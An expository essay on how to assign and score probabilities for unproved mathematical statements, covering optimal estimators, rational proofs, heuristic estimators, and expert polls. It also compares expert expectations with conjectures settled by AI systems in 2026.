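The guarantees of logical induction hold only in the limit of infinite time. An average score over a fixed family of questions can be calculated, and it suits MacFie's view that one should judge methods rather than single credences. A single question is a useless test. If the only question is whether 1,006,441 is prime, the best method is a program that prints 1 without calculating anything. For Goldbach's conjecture, either the program that always prints 1 or the one that always prints 0 gets a perfect score, and one can write both without knowing which is right.

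A short program can't store the answers to a large family of questions, so it has to work them out or estimate them. MacFie therefore fixes a family of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can decide, a probability distribution over them, and a limit on computation. A method takes any question in the family and returns a credence. The best method within the limit is the one with the lowest expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule.

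The person comparing the methods may use far more computing power than the methods do. The best method depends on the computing limit, so a credence is relative to the available computation, much as an ordinary conditional probability is relative to the evidence.

### Why the worst case is a poor test

Computer scientists often judge an algorithm by its worst result on any input. MacFie notes that by this standard it is optimal to assign every statement a credence of 1/2, unless some method within the computing budget solves the problem exactly.

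Always answering 1/2 gives a Brier score of 0.25 on every statement. A method whose worst score is below 0.25 must assign more than 0.5 to every true statement and less than 0.5 to every false one, so rounding its probabilities to 0 or 1 would give the right answer every time.

Suppose a method gives 0.99 to the right answer on all but one of a million questions, and 0.99 to the wrong answer on the last. Its average Brier score is about 0.0001, but its worst is 0.98, so a worst-case test ranks it below a method that always assigns 0.5. Averaging avoids this by assuming that nobody picks the questions to make the method score badly. MacFie describes this as the reasoner betting "against nature".

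### What a better score costs

Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagine that you are walking with a friend who sees the license plate 7614829. The friend guesses that the number is composite and offers you odds of 10 to 1, so you win $10 if it is prime and lose $1 if it is composite.

Near a large number n, about one integer in ln n is prime. For n = 7614829, ln n is 15.85, so the density is about 6.3%. A quick check shows that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide the number. Only 4/15 of all integers pass that test, so the credence that it is prime rises to 0.063 × 15/4, or about 24%. (Kosoy and Appel round the density to 6% and get 22%.) At 24% the bet is worth about $1.60 to you, so it is worth taking, although you would lose it because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

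We can measure the method's average accuracy on a number chosen at random from those near 7.6 million. The method divides the number by small primes in order. If one of them divides it, the method stops and assigns a credence of 0 that the number is prime. Otherwise, the credence is the share of primes among the numbers that pass. If d is the density of primes near 7.6 million and r is the credence for numbers that pass, then a share d/r of all the numbers pass. Each of these has an expected Brier score of r(1 − r), and the rest score 0, so the method's expected score is d(1 − r).

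| Method | Most divisions needed | Average divisions | Credence if no factor turns up | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Use the density of primes | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| Divide by 2, 3 and 5 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Divide by the primes below 100 | 25 | 5.3 | 0.52 | 0.030 |
| Divide by the primes below 1,000 | 168 | 19 | 0.80 | 0.013 |
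| Divide by every prime up to the square root | 402 | 35 | 1 | 0 |

The largest improvement in accuracy comes from knowing how rare primes are, which requires no divisions. Each extra division then improves accuracy by less than the last. Whether another division is worth computing depends on what the credence is for.

On the friend's plate, more work makes the score worse for a while. The density alone gives a Brier score of 0.004, dividing by 2, 3 and 5 gives 0.056, and dividing by all the primes below 100 gives 0.28. The credence rises above 60% before the 58th division, by 271, reduces it to zero. Scoring only this plate would rank the density alone above dividing by the primes below 100, although the density alone does worse on average.

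The accuracy gained from a given amount of computation also depends on the size of the numbers. Near 10^100, only about one integer in 230 is prime. Testing for divisibility by all 168 primes below 1,000 raises the credence for numbers with no such divisor to only about 5%, and lowers the expected score from 0.0043 to 0.0041. Continuing trial division up to the square root would take more than 10^47 divisions. Exact tests that do not look for factors are much faster, and an ordinary computer can run one on a hundred-digit number almost instantly. The best method for a given budget may therefore differ greatly from the best method for a slightly smaller one.

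### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy and Appel turn this kind of comparison into a definition for families whose questions can grow without limit. For each size k there is a probability distribution Dₖ over questions x. Let y(x) be 1 if the answer to x is yes and 0 if it is no. A method is efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of k. An efficient method P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every efficient rival Q,

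E[(P(k, x) − y(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − y(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions drawn from Dₖ. The allowance ε(k) may depend on the rival but must be negligible, which means that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power. In other words, no efficient rival has a noticeably lower expected Brier score on large questions. Without the allowance, a rival could win by storing the answers to a few questions.

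The license plate example doesn't fit this definition if k is the number of digits. A known exact test for primes runs in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator has to assign nearly all large numbers a probability close to 0 or 1. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge this and suggest a tighter limit on computation for the example.

For some families of statements, the optimal estimator assigns probability 1/2 to every statement, even when the score is an average. One example uses a function f that never gives two strings the same output and is one-way, meaning easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone picks two random k-bit strings, a and b, and publishes b and f(a). The question is whether a has an odd number of 1s in the positions where b has a 1. The published strings determine the answer, but no efficient method does noticeably better than always saying 1/2. The example depends on the existence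 of one-way functions, which nobody has proved, though much of cryptography assumes it.

### Calibration, uniqueness and existence

Optimal estimators are calibrated, because otherwise another efficient estimator could correct their errors and score better. Suppose P gives credences between 0.7 and 0.8 to a share α of the questions, and that these credences are too high by δ on average. Subtracting δ from each of them would lower the expected score by αδ². No efficient estimator can improve on P's score by more than ε, so δ is at most √(ε/α). If ε is 0.0001, the average error is at most 0.02 for a group that contains a quarter of the questions, and at most 0.1 for a group that contains 1% of them. For a group that contains 0.01% of them, the bound is 1, so it does not constrain the error.

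The rival has to know how large a correction to make, so Kosoy and Appel prove the result for methods that may use "advice", a short string prepared for each k, perhaps with a lot of computation. The same argument covers any group of questions that an efficient program can pick out. So the reasoner who gave 0.7 to every sentence, and missed that all the even-numbered ones were true, is calibrated overall but not optimal.

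They also prove that two optimal estimators for the same family nearly agree on average. If a third estimator outputs the mean of their two estimates, its expected Brier score is the average of their expected scores minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between the estimates. Since its score can't be more than ε below either of theirs, that mean squared difference is at most 4ε. Optimal estimates also behave like probabilities. For example, under slightly stricter definitions, if two answers exclude each other, adding their estimates gives an optimal estimate of the probability that one or the other holds.

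An optimal estimator need not exist. Under a version of the definition that measures errors more loosely, every family has one if enough advice is allowed. The proof uses the short program that scores best as the advice for each size and time limit, but there may be no way to compute which program that is.

Kosoy and Appel show that an estimator without advice can be optimal in this looser sense if one can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of the answers. Generating a question with its answer is often easier than answering a given question. For example, one can multiply two random primes and ask whether the smaller ends in 3. Whoever chose the primes knows the answer, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it. The estimator generates a sample of such questions, tries every program up to a certain length on them,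 and uses the one with the lowest average squared error. This brute-force form of machine learning is far too slow for practical use because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length.

Some families of questions have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose all questions of a given size have the same answer. An estimator given one bit of advice per size could then score perfectly. Kosoy and Appel prove that an optimal estimator without advice must do as well as estimators given a fixed number of advice bits, so it would have to be nearly perfect too. If no efficient program can find these answers, no optimal estimator without advice exists.

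### Paying an expert by the Brier score

All of these methods work with limited resources. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) consider a questioner, Arthur, who has little computing power but can hire an expert, Merlin, whose computing power is unlimited. Merlin only wants the highest expected payment and is neither honest nor malicious.

Arthur has a formula with n variables, each of which is true or false, and wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ combinations satisfy it. He can check any one combination quickly, but for a large n he can't check them all. He asks Merlin for the number and divides it by 2ⁿ to get a fraction q. Then he picks one combination at random, checks whether it satisfies the formula, and pays Merlin $1 minus the Brier score of q on that single result. (The payment in *Rational Proofs* is twice this, which doesn't change the incentive.)

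If the true fraction is f, the random combination satisfies the formula with probability f. Merlin's expected penalty is

(q − f)² + f(1 − f).

Merlin's expected penalty is lowest when q = f, so he does best by telling the truth. The algebra is the same as in the proof that the Brier score is strictly proper, but the probability now comes from Arthur's random choice, so nobody has to treat a mathematical fact as random. Arthur receives the exact count without a proof, and relies on Merlin being greedy and able to compute the count.

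If the fraction Merlin reports is off by e, he loses an expected e² dollars. For the formula "x or y or z", seven of the eight combinations of values make the formula true. Reporting six instead of seven raises the expected penalty from 7/64 to 8/64 of a dollar, or by about 1.6 cents. With 100 variables, a count that is off by one costs 2^−200 dollars, or about 6 × 10^−61. To make that mistake cost one cent, Arthur would have to offer more than 10^58 dollars. *Rational proofs for quantum computing* (2018) gives the general formula for the original payment, in which the expected loss is the sum of the squared errors over all outcomes.

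Arthur can estimate the fraction himself by checking 10,000 random combinations, and his estimate will usually be within 0.01 of the true value. He needs Merlin only for greater precision, but an error of 0.01 costs Merlin only a hundredth of a cent. If Merlin has to spend anything on exact counting, he may earn more by giving a rough estimate.

The small penalties cause another problem when Arthur asks several questions in a row. Merlin might lie on the first answer and accept a tiny loss if doing so led to better-paid questions later. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking each successive payment so much that all later payments together are worth less than the smallest possible loss from lying now. In theory this keeps Merlin honest, but with 100 variables the second payment would be at most about 10^−60 dollars. Later work, including *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap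 Guarantees* (2018), studies schemes in which a wrong answer costs the expert a guaranteed minimum amount.

### Which family a conjecture belongs to

The main objection to scoring methods by their average is that the result depends on the family of questions and on how often each question comes up. Someone who wants a credence in one conjecture has to place it in a family first, and MacFie lists this choice among the model's sources of subjectivity.

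The objection has less force when one family is part of another. The number on the license plate belongs to the family of numbers near 7.6 million, and also to the smaller family of those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A good method for the larger family already checks for small factors, so its estimate for this number reflects at least that check. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that, with enough advice, an optimal estimator stays nearly optimal on any part of the family that an efficient program can pick out. However, the allowance ε must be divided by that part's share of the questions, so the guarantee is a billion times weaker for a part that contains one question in a billion.

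The problem of choosing a distribution is more serious when the possible families of questions differ in how the questions were selected. Suppose a friend offers bets on whether the numbers on licence plates are prime, but secretly factors each number first and offers the bet only on composite ones. The digits and the reasoner's trial divisions are the same as they would be without this selection, but the credence in primality with the best average accuracy is now 0. Choosing the distribution therefore requires knowing something about how the friend selects plates, as well as about primes.

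Famous conjectures are closer to this second case, because people choose which ones to state and publicize. Goldbach's conjecture could be grouped with claims that have survived long computer searches or with claims about sums of primes, and there is no agreed distribution for either family. Such families may also include questions that no algorithm can decide. Kosoy and Appel doubt that the claim that no odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors has a meaningful probability, since nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet on it. One could replace a conjecture with a decidable question, such as whether it has a Lean proof of under a million characters, but a true conjecture might have no proof that short.

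MacFie replies that people tend to use the same rules of thumb across many problems, so it makes sense to evaluate those rules even if single credences remain partly subjective. For example, a mathematician who trusts patterns in small cases can test that habit on thousands of patterns that a computer can check further. Such tests give a good reason to prefer one habit to another, but a weaker reason to accept the resulting credence in Goldbach's conjecture, because the habit may work less well on famous conjectures than on the patterns used to test it.

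The choice of family would matter if mathematicians began to publish probabilities as results. In 1993 Doron Zeilberger imagined an abstract from around 2100 in which Goldbach's conjecture is said to be true with probability larger than 0.99999. On MacFie's model, readers could not interpret that number without knowing the family, the distribution and the computing limit behind it. MacFie adds that confidence would fall as people built on such results. If an argument relied on 100,000 independent claims, each with probability 0.99999, the chance that all of them were true would be about 37%.

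## Estimates judged by the arguments they take into account

A mathematician who calls Goldbach's conjecture almost certain is usually relying on an argument about the conjecture itself rather than on a family of similar conjectures. There are 250,000 ways to write 1,000,000 as a sum of two odd numbers, and about one odd number in six below a million is prime, so several thousand of those sums should consist of two primes. Larger even numbers have more such sums, and it would be strange if, for some number, none of them consisted of two primes. The argument isn't a proof, because the primes could follow some pattern that nobody has noticed.

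On one view, a credence in an unproved statement is good if it gives proper weight to every relevant argument found so far. People can then criticize a credence long before anyone settles the statement, and without first agreeing on a family of questions.

### Primes as random numbers

In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed modelling the primes as a random set that contains each whole number x above 1 with probability 1/ln x. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), mathematicians consider a statement likely to be true of the primes if it is true of the random set with high probability.

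Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, about one x in 85 would start a twin pair, so there should be about 1.2 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091.

Some of that excess is luck, but the assumption of independence is also wrong. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance, because a prime x above 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so 3 divides x + 2 half the time instead of a third. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood worked out the combined effect of all such corrections, which raises the estimate by about 32%. Below 100 million, the corrected estimate is 440,368 pairs and the actual number is 440,312. Without the correction, the estimate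 would be about 333,500.

In the random model, the expected number of twin primes grows without limit, so the model gives probability 1 to the conjecture that there are infinitely many. But the uncorrected model also gives probability 1 to the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, although 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities account only for chance within the model, and not for the possibility that someone will notice a connection that changes the estimate. A model probability of 1 therefore does not justify a credence of 1, as with the random model of pi's digits.

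The model can also be slightly but systematically wrong. It treats primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 the same as primes that leave remainder 3. But *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that there are usually slightly more of the second kind up to any given number. The first kind does not outnumber the second until 26,861.

### Counting solutions to Fermat's equation

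The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers for n above 2, is long, but a rough estimate of the number of solutions takes a few lines. There are about N³ triples (a, b, c) of positive integers up to N. For most of them, aⁿ + bⁿ − cⁿ is roughly the size of Nⁿ. If it behaved like a random integer of that size, it would be zero with probability about N^(−n), so we should expect about N^(3−n) solutions with numbers around N.

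Adding this up for N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gives the expected number of solutions. For n = 4 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2, and most of it comes from numbers small enough to check by hand. For n = 2 the terms keep growing, and the equation does have many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². For n = 3 every term is 1, so the expected number grows without limit, though very slowly.

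*Some probabilistic remarks on Fermat's last theorem* (Erdős and Ulam, 1971) proves a precise version of this for random sequences about as dense as the nth powers. With probability 1, the equation has only finitely many solutions in such a sequence if n is greater than 3, and infinitely many if n is 3 or less.

With a more careful count, Christiano and colleagues estimate a 2.8% chance of a solution for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5 and 0.005% for all higher exponents together. They then revise the figure for n = 4 as they notice further arguments.

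| Argument added | Chance of a solution for n = 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| No solution has 6 as the larger of a and b | 2.3% |
| Multiples of a solution are also solutions, so only triples without a common factor need counting | 1.4% |
| Fourth powers and the sums a⁴ + b⁴ are both more common at the lower end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave only remainders 0 and 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

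Checking more small cases soon makes the chance of a solution for any n above 3 as low as 0.01%.

For cubes, the count predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and a 5% chance that there are none. A search finds none. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this formula. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This argument lowers the probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0.

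In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. There are about N⁴ sets of four numbers up to N, each with a chance of about N^(−4) of satisfying the equation, so the simple count again predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. This time solutions do exist. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. The simple count gives the same prediction for this equation as for the one with cubes, so distinguishing them takes a further argument.

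### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues call the assumption behind these estimates the presumption of independence. If nothing suggests that two quantities are related, one estimates the average of their product by multiplying their averages, and revises the estimate if a connection is found. They ask whether a computer program could apply this rule as strictly as a proof checker applies the rules of logic.

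A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments, and returns an estimate of the quantity. For a statement, the quantity is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the estimate is a probability. An estimator returns a number even without any arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no result about a statement until it receives a valid proof. An estimator should also adjust its estimate as soon as it receives the argument about twin primes, while a logical inductor would give weight to such arguments only after they had predicted many other results.

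A good estimator, they suggest, should have six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- For any proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
- Repeating or rearranging arguments does not change it either.
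- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint estimates of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are then all 1/2. Exactly one of these products is 1, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

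Another candidate assumes independence at every step of a calculation. The paper applies this to a small logic circuit with three random input bits, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate results is 1. Each intermediate result has an estimated 3/8 chance of being 1, so the estimate for the output is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The true chance is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because the two intermediate results share an input.

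A more sophisticated method, called cumulant propagation, tracks chosen correlations between intermediate results and treats the rest as zero. It has every property except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the method has calculated that Y has correlation 0.9 with both X and Z. It has not calculated the correlation between X and Z, so it uses 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although the average of a square can't be negative.

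A better guess for the missing correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. This method works for pairs of quantities, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient equivalent for relationships among many quantities. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would throw away information, and the estimate of a sum would no longer always equal the sum of the estimates.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for logic circuits that makes the opposite compromise. The method, which is based on linear programming, gives estimates that add up and respect proofs, but arguments with no useful information can change them. So far, the view has been more useful for finding faults in credences than for producing them. For example, someone who knows that x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd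 prime, and still expects 333,500 twin primes below 100 million, has made an identifiable mistake.

### Errors an estimator should not be able to predict

The 2024 paper also proposes requiring that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Without any arguments, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate of Y is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. With proofs of all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, which is the true value.

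Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The first condition, iterated estimation, says that for every set Π′ contained in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

This means the estimator's guess about its own later estimate must equal its current estimate. Before the proof of the first digit arrives, the digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so the next estimate could be any of ten values from 85.5 to 94.5. These values average 90, the current estimate.

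An estimator could also meet this condition if it learned the first digit from the proof but left its estimate of the sum at 90. The second condition, error orthogonality, rules this out. For any other quantity X, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π, it requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The error in the estimate of Y should be uncorrelated with anything the estimator could work out from the same arguments. Let X be the first digit, let Π and Π₁ contain only the proof of that digit, and let Π₂ be empty. The estimate of X is the digit itself. If the estimate of Y stays at 90, its expected error is X − 4.5. The average of (X − 4.5) × X over the ten possible digits is 8.25, so the estimator fails the test. If the estimator also uses the proof to update its estimate of Y, the expected error is 0 for every digit, so the estimator passes.

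Both conditions are hard to use because they concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. A program could recognize such expressions and return the required value without being any good at estimating anything else. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring errors to average out over a distribution of problems. In one simple problem, finding the right weights for just two arguments was at least as hard as the counting task for which Arthur hired Merlin. In another, the combined estimate could be negative for a quantity that is never negative. The choice of distribution also seemed arbitrary, as it does when average-case scoring is applied to famous conjectures. They concluded that they had not yet found a satisfactory formal version of the requirement.

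### Selected arguments and admissible ones

Someone can mislead an estimator with true arguments by choosing which ones to present. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. Proving only those nine moves the estimate to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, which is further from the true sum of 78 than the initial estimate of 90. Proving only the other eleven, which add up to 18, moves it to 58.5. A teacher can manipulate a coherent reasoner in much the same way by choosing which theorems to present.

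Letting two opponents take turns doesn't solve the problem. In a simplified version of an example from the 2022 paper, 100 numbers are 2 and 200 are −1, so their sum is 0. An estimator given only these proportions starts at 0. One side reveals a 2 on each turn, and the other can only reply with a −1. After fifty turns each, the estimate is 50.

Someone who knows how the arguments were selected can correct for the selection. If a person proves all the digits that are 5 or more, the other 11 must lie between 0 and 4 and average about 2, so a sensible estimate of the sum is 60 + 11 × 2 = 82. A heuristic estimator can't make this correction, because it receives the arguments without any information about who chose them or why. One proposal, called surprise accounting, penalizes an argument for each computation it contains. This favors a short argument that explains a lot over a long list of selected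 values, but an estimator that is given such a list can still be misled by it.

There is also no agreed list of admissible arguments. Mathematicians decide informally when Cramér's model applies and which corrections it needs. An argument that could add any true property of the primes to the model could reach any conclusion. Mathematicians also use reasons that have little to do with independence. For example, Christiano and colleagues mention that a theorem containing the constant 3.14158 looks wrong because the constant should probably be π.

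One proposed test of an estimator uses a private collection of convincing informal arguments. Each argument should have a formal version that leads the estimator to the expected conclusion and keeps it there, even when the estimator also receives misleading arguments. The test's weakness is that people must decide in advance which conclusions are safe. Judges who knew only the simple count for cubes might have expected infinitely many solutions, and would then have penalized an estimator for accepting the argument that there are none.

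The view would be stronger if every extreme failure of independence had a checkable reason. Gowers has suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason, and the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible logic circuits. Suppose such a circuit has 30 input bits and 30 output bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and if the outputs were random, about 1,024 of those inputs would have outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none would is about 1 in 10^445.

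The conjecture is that some efficient program accepts a short piece of evidence for every circuit with this property, but accepts no evidence for 99% of random circuits. This is weaker than asking for a proof, since the program may accept evidence for a few circuits that lack the property. Even if the conjecture is true, the evidence might be very hard to find.

### Scoring estimators on quantities that can be computed

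An estimator can still be scored on quantities that require too much computation for it but not for the scorer. The test needs many quantities, because a valid argument can make a single estimate worse. In the digit example, the squared error rises from 12² = 144 to 12.5² = 156.25 after the first digit is proved. If the digits behave like random ones, the mean squared error over many such sums should start at 165 and fall by 8.25 with each proof. A scorer can check whether an estimator improves by that much.

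The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has run a test of this kind on neural networks. It hopes to estimate the chance of rare AI failures that random testing would miss. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks whose weights are random but known, so the average output over all inputs is a definite quantity, though usually too hard to calculate exactly. The usual way to estimate it is to run the network on random inputs. The paper's method uses cumulants to approximate how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs.

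On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method had a lower mean squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that estimates based on arguments can be accurate with little computation. However, these networks had random weights, which suit the presumption of independence, and trained networks have more structure. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton reported experiments on small language models in which the best sampling methods still beat those that analyzed the models' internal workings.

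Squared error is a poor guide for judging estimates of tiny probabilities. If the true chance of an event is one in a million, estimates of zero and two in a million have the same squared error. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* notes that a lazy guess of zero is therefore hard to beat. The logarithmic score distinguishes the two estimates because it gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero if the event happens.

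A scorer can test credences by asking whether an equation has a solution in numbers up to some limit, then searching for one. For cubes up to a million, the simple count gives a 95% chance of a solution, but there is none, so its Brier score is 0.90. For fourth powers, it gives at most 2.8%, and its score is less than 0.001. An estimator that was also given the argument that large solutions come from small ones could score close to 0 on both. Average scores over hundreds of equations would show how often the simple count misses structure and which arguments correct it.

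The search has to go far enough for the structure to matter, though. For cubes up to 100, the expected number of solutions from the count is only about one. The chance of finding none would be about 37%, so finding none would be weak evidence that the count had missed something.

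## How often believed conjectures turn out to be true

Mathematicians are often confident about the famous conjectures in their field long before anyone has a proof. In 2026 AI systems settled several of these conjectures within a few months, so we can now compare some of that confidence with the results. However, few people had recorded a probability beforehand, and the settled problems are not a random sample.

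### Polls on P versus NP

The best numerical record of expert opinion concerns whether P equals NP, a question that was still open in November 2026. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly.

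The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled colleagues three times on whether P equals NP. *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002) reported the answers of 100 people, most of them theorists, reached through newsgroups and email. His *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* gives the results of all three polls.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Share for P ≠ NP | Share among those who chose a side |
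|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 61% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 83% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% | 88% |

Among respondents who chose a side, the share hardly changed between 2002 and 2019. The blog post *Guess Which Way?* (2024) concludes from the overall rise from 61% to 88% that researchers have become more confident, but the polls also differed in the answers they allowed. In 2002, 22 people offered no opinion and others gave answers such as "independent of the axioms". Gasarch's 2019 poll used an online form that forced a yes or a no on most questions, according to *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019).

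These percentages measure how many respondents chose each answer, not how confident they were. If every respondent had a credence of 0.6 in P ≠ NP and had to pick a side, 100% would pick P ≠ NP. Some respondents were clearly much more confident than 0.6. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Scott Aaronson compares the grounds for believing P ≠ NP to the grounds for not expecting to be eaten by a giant marmoset from Venus. In 2019, 99% of the experts chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the other respondents, but Gasarch decided who counted as an expert.

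The 2019 poll also came close to asking for the probability that P ≠ NP given that the question is settled. It asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three respected colleagues telling them that the problem had been resolved, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 72 stuck with P ≠ NP and 17 switched to P = NP. Gasarch would have switched too. *My response to the Gasarch P vs NP poll* (2011) gives the reason for switching, which is that its writer was more confident that P ≠ NP would be hard to prove than that it was true.

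Even someone with a credence of 0.9 in P ≠ NP can consistently switch, if a proof of P = NP would be far easier to find. (Some respondents stayed put for another reason, which was that the three colleagues named in the question all believed P ≠ NP.)

A lack of progress can also make people doubt a statement. All 13 people who answered in 2012 thought that random choices do not let fast algorithms solve more problems, but 33 of 94 disagreed in 2019. Gasarch suggested that slow progress may be one cause and gave the example of L = RL, a similar statement about algorithms with very little memory. L = RL seemed harder to prove than it had ten years earlier, and he wondered whether it might be false. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists part of a large release of AI-generated papers from October 2026, includes a proof that L = RL.

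### Famous problems settled in 2026

Among the famous problems settled in 2026, the Riemann hypothesis has the clearest record of probabilities assigned before the proof. Gowers had given it at least 90%, and the Metaculus forecast was 92%. Both scored well when Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof showed that the hypothesis was true. Verbal reports of expert opinion were less consistent. In the comments on *Guess Which Way?*, one person knew of no expert who doubted the hypothesis, while another recalled that Andrew Odlyzko, who has computed many of the zeros, took seriously the idea that it might be false. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes the proof as a huge surprise because it came so soon and because an AI found it.

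For the other problems, the evidence of what people expected is almost entirely verbal. The unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946, concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In an arrangement based on a square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Most mathematicians expected the known arrangement to be essentially the best, according to the essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026). An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof came up while the company was evaluating an unreleased model.

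The Jacobian conjecture says, roughly, that a system of polynomial formulas can be reversed by other polynomial formulas whenever a certain determinant calculated from it is a nonzero constant. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample on July 19, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The essay also says that people had been trying to prove the conjecture, which suggests they believed it, although people also try to prove statements they are unsure of.

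The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how fast the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows with n. OpenAI's October release showed that it is at most 9/4, and on November 24 the company released a proof that it is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier wrote that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

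It is harder to tell what mathematicians expected for two other problems. On December 2 Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. There was some reason to suspect that the answer was no. In Gasarch's first poll, Béla Bollobás mentions Charles Read, who was famous for finding operators without such a subspace on other kinds of space. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. OpenAI published a proof in September that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and in November Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that they can without such a force.

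| Statement | Outcome | Evidence of what people expected |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis | True | Credences of about 90% |
| The unit distance conjecture | False | "Most" expected it to hold |
| The Jacobian conjecture | False in three or more dimensions | People had been trying to prove it |
| The matrix multiplication exponent is 2 | False | "Many" expected it |
| Every such operator has an invariant subspace | False | Unclear |
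| Fluid flow never reaches infinite speed | False | Unclear |

Suppose experts had given the same credence c to each of the first four statements. Only one is true, so the mean Brier score would be [(1 − c)² + 3c²]/4. It is not clear which side the experts would have favored on the last two statements, so the table below shows both possibilities.

| Credence in the favored answer | First four | All six, if experts favored "true" for the last two | All six, if experts favored "false" for the last two |
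|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

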